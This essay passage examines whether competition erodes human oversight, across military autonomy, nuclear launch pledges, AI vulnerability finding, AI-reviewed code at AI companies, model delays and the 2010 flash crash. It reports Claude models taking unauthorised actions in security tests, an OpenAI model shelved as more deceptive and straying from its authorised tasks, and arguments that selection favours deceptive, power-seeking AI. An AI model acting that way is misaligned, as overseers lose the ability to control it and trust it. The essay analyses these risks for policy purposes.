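Replicator fell well short of its target. The Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025, according to a former defence official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Late that year the Pentagon folded the programme into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) compares that sum with the group's original 2026 allocation of $225.9 million. Spending of $54 billion weakens Scharre's argument that military AI is too small a part of the budget for an arms race,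 but it doesn't show that China's spending caused the increase or that the weapons will fire without human approval.

In March 2026 the group's director, Marks, told the Senate that AI and autonomy would secure "a generational military advantage". In terms of the two-player example, Marks described the hope of getting 4 by automating alone, whereas Work described the fear of being left with 1.

In the January AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote more directly that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". Under the strategy, new AI models are to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, and a new board can waive requirements not set by law. The department is also to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

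That is a judgement that c is small compared with the gain, but it concerns the speed of AI adoption, and the strategy does not order anyone to stop approving shots. The more immediate danger, which Scharre raised in 2021, is that fear of falling behind would lead militaries to cut corners on testing. Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. If less testing leads commanders to underestimate accidents, automatic fire could also look more attractive than it is.

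Chinese and Russian official statements are more guarded. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes a November 2025 Chinese white paper that calls for people to bear ultimate responsibility and for all relevant weapons to stay under human control. Russia told the United Nations in December 2024 it considered human control of weapons with AI "an important constraint", but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements. Neither statement describes pressure to match a rival's speed.

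Some Chinese military writers discuss that pressure. Scharre cites Chinese scholars, including Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College, on a possible battlefield "singularity" at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Their articles are not government policy, and diplomatic statements don't prove what a military builds. American officials also appear more alarmed partly because they argue about budgets in public.

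Dasdan presents the war in Ukraine as an example of competitive pressure because both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones. But this is again a race to field more drones, and Ukraine's reasons for automating final guidance have little to do with how quickly Russian commanders make decisions.

### Nuclear launch decisions

If fear of a faster enemy were enough to remove people from firing decisions, it should have removed them from decisions about nuclear weapons. Ballistic missiles can arrive within 10 to 30 minutes, and a leader who waits may lose weapons or be killed before giving an order.

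The Soviet Union went part of the way with Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand". Accounts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to Horowitz, most describe something like this:

1. The system detects a nuclear attack and notifies the General Staff, the top military command.
2. It waits for a response.
3. If none comes, it transfers launch authority to local commanders.
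4. It fires communication rockets that carry the order to launch.

On this account, Perimeter could start the retaliation, though officers remained in the chain. It addressed the fear that a first strike would kill everyone who could order a reply. It may have made waiting safer, since leaders who trust that retaliation will follow have less need to launch on an uncertain warning. The American system for sending launch orders also ran automatically, but only after a person had activated it.

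By 2026, India, Pakistan and all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had publicly supported human control. The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. The table gives some of the pledges it quotes.

| Government | Date | What should stay under human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
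| United States and China | November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| India | February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons |
| United States | May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions, "in all cases" |
| Russia | 2026 | Nuclear weapons generally, with human judgement playing "a decisive role" |

The 2024 statement by presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is narrower than the American pledges. An AI that told a leader an attack was under way would not break it, even if the leader had five minutes and no other evidence. The American pledges include the word "informing", which extends them to the warnings that leaders receive. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) found little clarity about national positions or what "human control" means. The Arms Control Association reports that the major nuclear powers are holding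 no active talks on how to enforce human control.

These pledges are good evidence that governments see an advantage in promising restraint, but weaker evidence of how their systems work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a pledge, and cite Perimeter as a precedent. Ten minutes is also much longer than the 13 seconds a ship's crew may have to respond to a supersonic missile. A government could keep human control of nuclear launches and still automate drone combat.

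The restraint fits the two-player example, because an accidental nuclear launch would do enormous harm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an enemy might manipulate the data an AI receives, and that there are no past nuclear wars to train one on.

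A country that can absorb an attack and still retaliate also gains little from speed. Horowitz considers confidence in this "second-strike" ability the most important influence on whether states take dangerous risks with AI. A country that expects its submarines to survive can wait to see whether a warning is real, so it has less reason to automate than one that expects to lose its weapons in the first attack.

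AI could weaken that confidence by helping an enemy track submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts this will be easy, because launchers move before a strike arrives, and underwater drones have limited power and struggle to communicate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) also argue, in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, that more autonomous systems could reduce accidents and give leaders longer to decide in a crisis, if militaries use them properly.

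A race in conventional weapons could put pressure on nuclear decisions. Horowitz describes the fear that a country might lose a fast, automated war before its leaders could make a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons. Leaders with this fear might respond by authorizing commanders in advance to launch, or by planning to launch as soon as a warning arrived. But nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat, so faster fighting would not necessarily change their plans unless it also threatened the weapons and communications they would need to retaliate.

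## Whether competition erodes oversight of AI outside weapons

AI systems now write code and report security flaws faster than people can check them, which puts programmers in a position a little like that of an air defence crew during a mass attack. The history of automatic fire suggests four conditions that push an organisation to stop checking each of a machine's decisions:

1. Decisions outnumber reviewers, so checking each one properly would take more time than the staff have.
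2. Delay is costly, because harm can happen while a decision waits.
3. Rivals gain from the delay.
4. Errors fall on other people, or appear so late that nobody connects them with the missing check.

Only the third condition involves competition. A public hospital with no rivals could still stop having a doctor check every scan if it had too few doctors for the number of scans. The fourth condition removes an important restraint on automatic fire, the harm a military suffers when it shoots down its own jets.

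A short formula shows how the conditions interact. Suppose a machine's decision has a probability q of being wrong, a reviewer catches a share k of the errors, and each error does harm L, of which the company bears a share s. If a review costs r in staff time and t in delay, the company gains by reviewing when

q × k × s × L > r + t

Suppose one decision in 100 is wrong, each error does $100,000 of harm, and reviewers catch half the errors. A review then prevents $500 of harm on average. If it costs $100 in staff time and $100 in delay, a company that bears all the harm will review every decision. A company that bears only 30% of the harm saves itself $150 per review, less than the $200 cost, so it will skip the review even though its customers would have gained from it.

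Competition can have the same effect by making delay more expensive. If a rival would take $500 of business during the delay, even a company that bears all the harm will skip the review. But much of that $500 only moves from one company to another, so society might still be better off with the review.

### Software flaws

By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers can exploit, had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers actually exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

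Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how a backlog builds up. Since April 2026 the programme has given outside organisations access to the company's models to look for software flaws. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, and many of its maintainers are volunteers. The figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard.

| Open-source findings by 2 November 2026 | Number |
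|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Flaws that maintainers had fixed | 629 |

About 28,000 possible flaws had therefore received no outside review and had not gone to a maintainer. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by 8 October the company had counted just over 29,000 candidates and reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, the models had added roughly 9,000 candidates, while reviewers had checked only a few hundred more. Even at their earlier average of about 1,000 a month, the reviewers would need more than two years to clear the backlog.

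Maintainers are struggling too. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Just 15 of the 217 fixes appeared between September and November. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) disputes part of VulnCheck's reading and notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Large companies can assign more staff, much as a military can add crews. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

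Delay is certainly harmful in software security. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says Anthropic's Mythos Preview model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. A maintainer who waits a week to fix a published flaw may give attackers most of that week to use it.

There is still little evidence that AI-written code fixes routinely reach users without human approval. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning a company's own code, suggests fixes, but a person has to approve each one before it goes into use. Anthropic's product description, *Claude Security*, also says that people review proposed changes.

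Oversight has weakened at an earlier step, when someone decides whether a reported flaw is real. More than 60% of Anthropic's reports to maintainers skipped the outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked to receive every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the reports he received through Glasswing and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because curl is only one project and the firms count some real bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix. But Stenberg loses time on each false report while Anthropic loses very little, which is the fourth condition.

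Competition explains little of this. Maintainers of open-source projects aren't competing with one another, and they would get just as many reports if they were. Like a Ukrainian gun crew, they are under pressure from attackers and from the number of things they have to check. Competition may matter more to the AI companies, since a long list of discovered flaws helps them advertise a model.

### Code that nobody has read in full

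Competition is a more plausible cause inside the AI companies. Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its shared codebase, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported a similar share in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. An engineer who used to spend five hours a week reviewing code would need 40 to check eight times as much with the same care.

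The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review had become the constraint at Anthropic by June. The team behind Claude Code, the company's programming tool, has responded by deliberately cutting human review. In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026), Wang and two co-authors write that the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts, which undo changes already merged.

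paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, describes the process. Claude first runs tests on a change. Several AI agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each bug is real. A separate review covers security. Finally, a classifier judges how risky the change is and sets the number of human reviewers, which can be zero. The team also has a rule, "You land it, you own it", which resembles the Navy's principle that a captain answers for every missile an Aegis ship fires.

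From June to September, the team's merged changes more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are good results, but the number of reverted changes may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, that number would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Reverts also include only mistakes that someone notices, so these figures would miss a security hole that attackers discover next year.

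The AI reviewers may share one another's blind spots. The programmer paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude, and reports 51 cases in which a second model, possibly from another developer, checked a change that Claude had passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. One programmer's logs are weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, but a similar problem occurred in 2003, when several Patriot units reported the same false missile and became more confident because they agreed.

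Human reviewers miss bugs too. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic calculated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused past incidents on its website. This is a strong reason to add an AI reviewer, but it doesn't show that a company can safely remove the human one.

A reviewer who reads only some of the changes may also lose track of how the whole program works. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code and that nobody keeps a complete picture of it. Air defence operators who stop identifying tracks themselves have a similar problem when they need to step in. People have kept more of the work in AI research. HotHardware describes choosing which problems are worth solving as Claude's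 main weakness, so people still set the direction even when the model runs the experiments.

Other software companies have also begun to merge changes without human review. Meta does so for changes that its software rates as low-risk. According to Zartis, a software company, those changes were reverted a third as often as the others and led to serious incidents a fiftieth as often. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of human reviewers, because Meta sends them the riskier changes. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* reports that more than 19% of changes at Intercom, which makes customer service software, go through without a human reviewer.

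The practice may be common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in finding that people can't keep up. Organisations that rely on AI review may also have people look at the code.

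The companies mostly attribute these changes to the volume of code and say little about rivals. Volume and competition are hard to separate as causes, because a company could choose to write less code, and fear of falling behind is an obvious reason not to.

### Delaying a model

AI companies have been more willing to slow down over large decisions. After Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests, Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

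In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI and described steps Anthropic had taken alone. One was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay.

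OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up some commercial advantage by waiting, but releasing a model that deceives its customers would have hurt the company too.

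These cases are evidence against the idea that competition always erodes oversight. They also fit the four conditions, because a company makes only a few decisions a year about training or releasing a major model. Senior staff can study each one for weeks, which nobody could do for thousands of code changes. A company could therefore become more careful about launching models while its staff read less of the code behind them.

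Anthropic's delay may achieve less than the sacrifice suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how outsiders could tell a real pause from a normal gap between training runs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of separate decisions to slow down.

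Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution. Some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in adopting it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He has an obvious interest in believing in it, but it is plausible where staff or customers can see the practice. They are much less likely to notice how many people read each code change.

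### A rule that slowed every trader

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 led to a rule that slowed all competitors in the stock market at once. By that afternoon, the Dow Jones index of American shares had fallen nearly 1,000 points, about 9%, from its opening level. It recovered most of the later part of that fall within about 20 minutes. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

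At 14:32 a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a broad share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

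In one 14-second period, high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 14:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Contract prices then steadied and began to recover, but many individual shares were still falling, and some sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from recent values.

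Before the crash, a trading firm that added human approval to every order would have lost business to faster firms. Exchanges had a similar problem if they slowed down alone. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares on the afternoon of the crash, traders could send their orders to other exchanges. In June 2010 regulators approved a rule that required every American exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule at first covered only the largest companies' shares. Regulators later replaced it with limits on how far a price can move, and tightened the older rules for halting the whole market.

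A trading halt that applies to every firm changes the incentives because no firm can profit by trading through it. Trading otherwise stays automated, with no person approving each order, but people get a few minutes to find out what is wrong when prices move unusually fast. In this respect a halt is closer to the limits on an automatic weapon than to a requirement for human approval.

Trading halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds whose value depended on the halted shares. The rule works as well as it does partly because regulators have direct authority over the exchanges and a clear trigger, the price, whereas no single number shows that an AI company is checking too little.

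| Condition | Open-source security | Code at AI companies | Launching a major model | Share trading before June 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions outnumber reviewers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delay is costly | Yes, once attackers know of a flaw | Usually moderate | Yes, over weeks | Yes, within a fraction of a second |
| Rivals gain from delay | Attackers gain more than rivals do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
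| Errors fall on others or appear late | Both | Often both | Possibly both | They fall partly on others but appear within minutes |

### Why delegation might spread

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects natural selection to favour AI systems that act with little oversight and, eventually, systems that deceive people and seek power. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) sets out his reasoning. Evolution needs things that vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build many kinds, reuse features of earlier ones and copy whatever succeeds. A company that lets its systems act without approval may save enough time and money to outgrow a cautious rival, or force the rival to copy it.

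How quickly competition erodes oversight depends on how much companies gain by delegating more to AI. Suppose the companies that delegate more start with a tenth of the market and grow 10% faster each year than the cautious ones. They would take about 23 years to reach half the market, or between five and six years if they grew 50% faster. Regulators could respond in time to the first case much more easily than to the second.

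The main objection to the claim that competition erodes oversight is that people do much of the selecting among AI systems. Farmers bred animals to be docile, and customers, insurers and courts can similarly favour AI systems that are safe to use. If mistakes cost a company more than delegation saves it, cautious companies will grow faster. The Claude Code team considers both savings and mistakes, since it tries to use less human time but stops if reverts or incidents rise. However, this selection favours systems with few visible errors and does not remove hidden ones.

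Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that people could lose influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so ordinary people have some influence because they can strike, shop elsewhere or refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will have less reason to serve people they no longer need. A company or country that held back from replacing people with AI might lose out to one that did not, and those who gained wealth from AI could use that wealth to shape politics and culture.

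Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class this as a systemic risk, one that arises from how AI fits into society and doesn't require any single system to behave badly. They treat competitive pressure as worsening every kind of AI risk.

Critics can reply that people have other sources of power. Pensioners don't work, but they vote, own property and have legal rights, and most democracies take their interests seriously. AI could also help citizens follow what governments and companies are doing. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such rights may weaken once nobody depends on the people who hold them. That change would take many years, so the evidence from a few years of AI-written code can't confirm it or rule it out.

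### Where air defence is a poor guide

A wrongful shootdown is hard to miss, and the military that fired often loses its own aircraft, but poor oversight of software can do harm that stays hidden for years. Anthropic's models found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs, including some that had survived decades of expert review. Software errors can therefore surface very late, and human reviewers have missed many of them.

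Dasdan explains that if organisations share the harm from a bad decision equally, each bears a smaller part of it as the group grows and so has less reason to hold back. Voluntary restraint would therefore be harder for thousands of software companies than for the handful of companies that build the most advanced models.

In other ways, human oversight should be easier to keep for civilian AI than for weapons. A ship's crew may have 13 seconds to judge a supersonic missile, but most code changes can wait until the next morning. Programmers can also often undo a bad change, though not a theft of data that it allowed.

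Software companies can also measure what human review adds, which air defenders can hardly do because wrongful shootdowns are so rare. A company could randomly send half of its low-risk changes to a human reviewer and accept the rest without review. If review cut the revert rate from 1% to 0.5%, about 4,700 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Such an experiment would avoid the problem with Meta's comparison, though it would still miss errors that appear only years later.

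Governments have more power over companies than over rival militaries. A national regulator could require every company to keep human approval for certain changes, so none would lose customers to a domestic rival by complying. A company acting alone has no such protection, as Anthropic found when it sought limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Amodei's proposed law would include limits on how fast companies may use AI to improve AI.

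A national law can't bind foreign competitors. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could weaken safety practices and the rules that govern them. They do not think China is yet set on such a race, which would make it easier for the United States to slow its own companies. Lifland is less hopeful about the United States acting alone. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.
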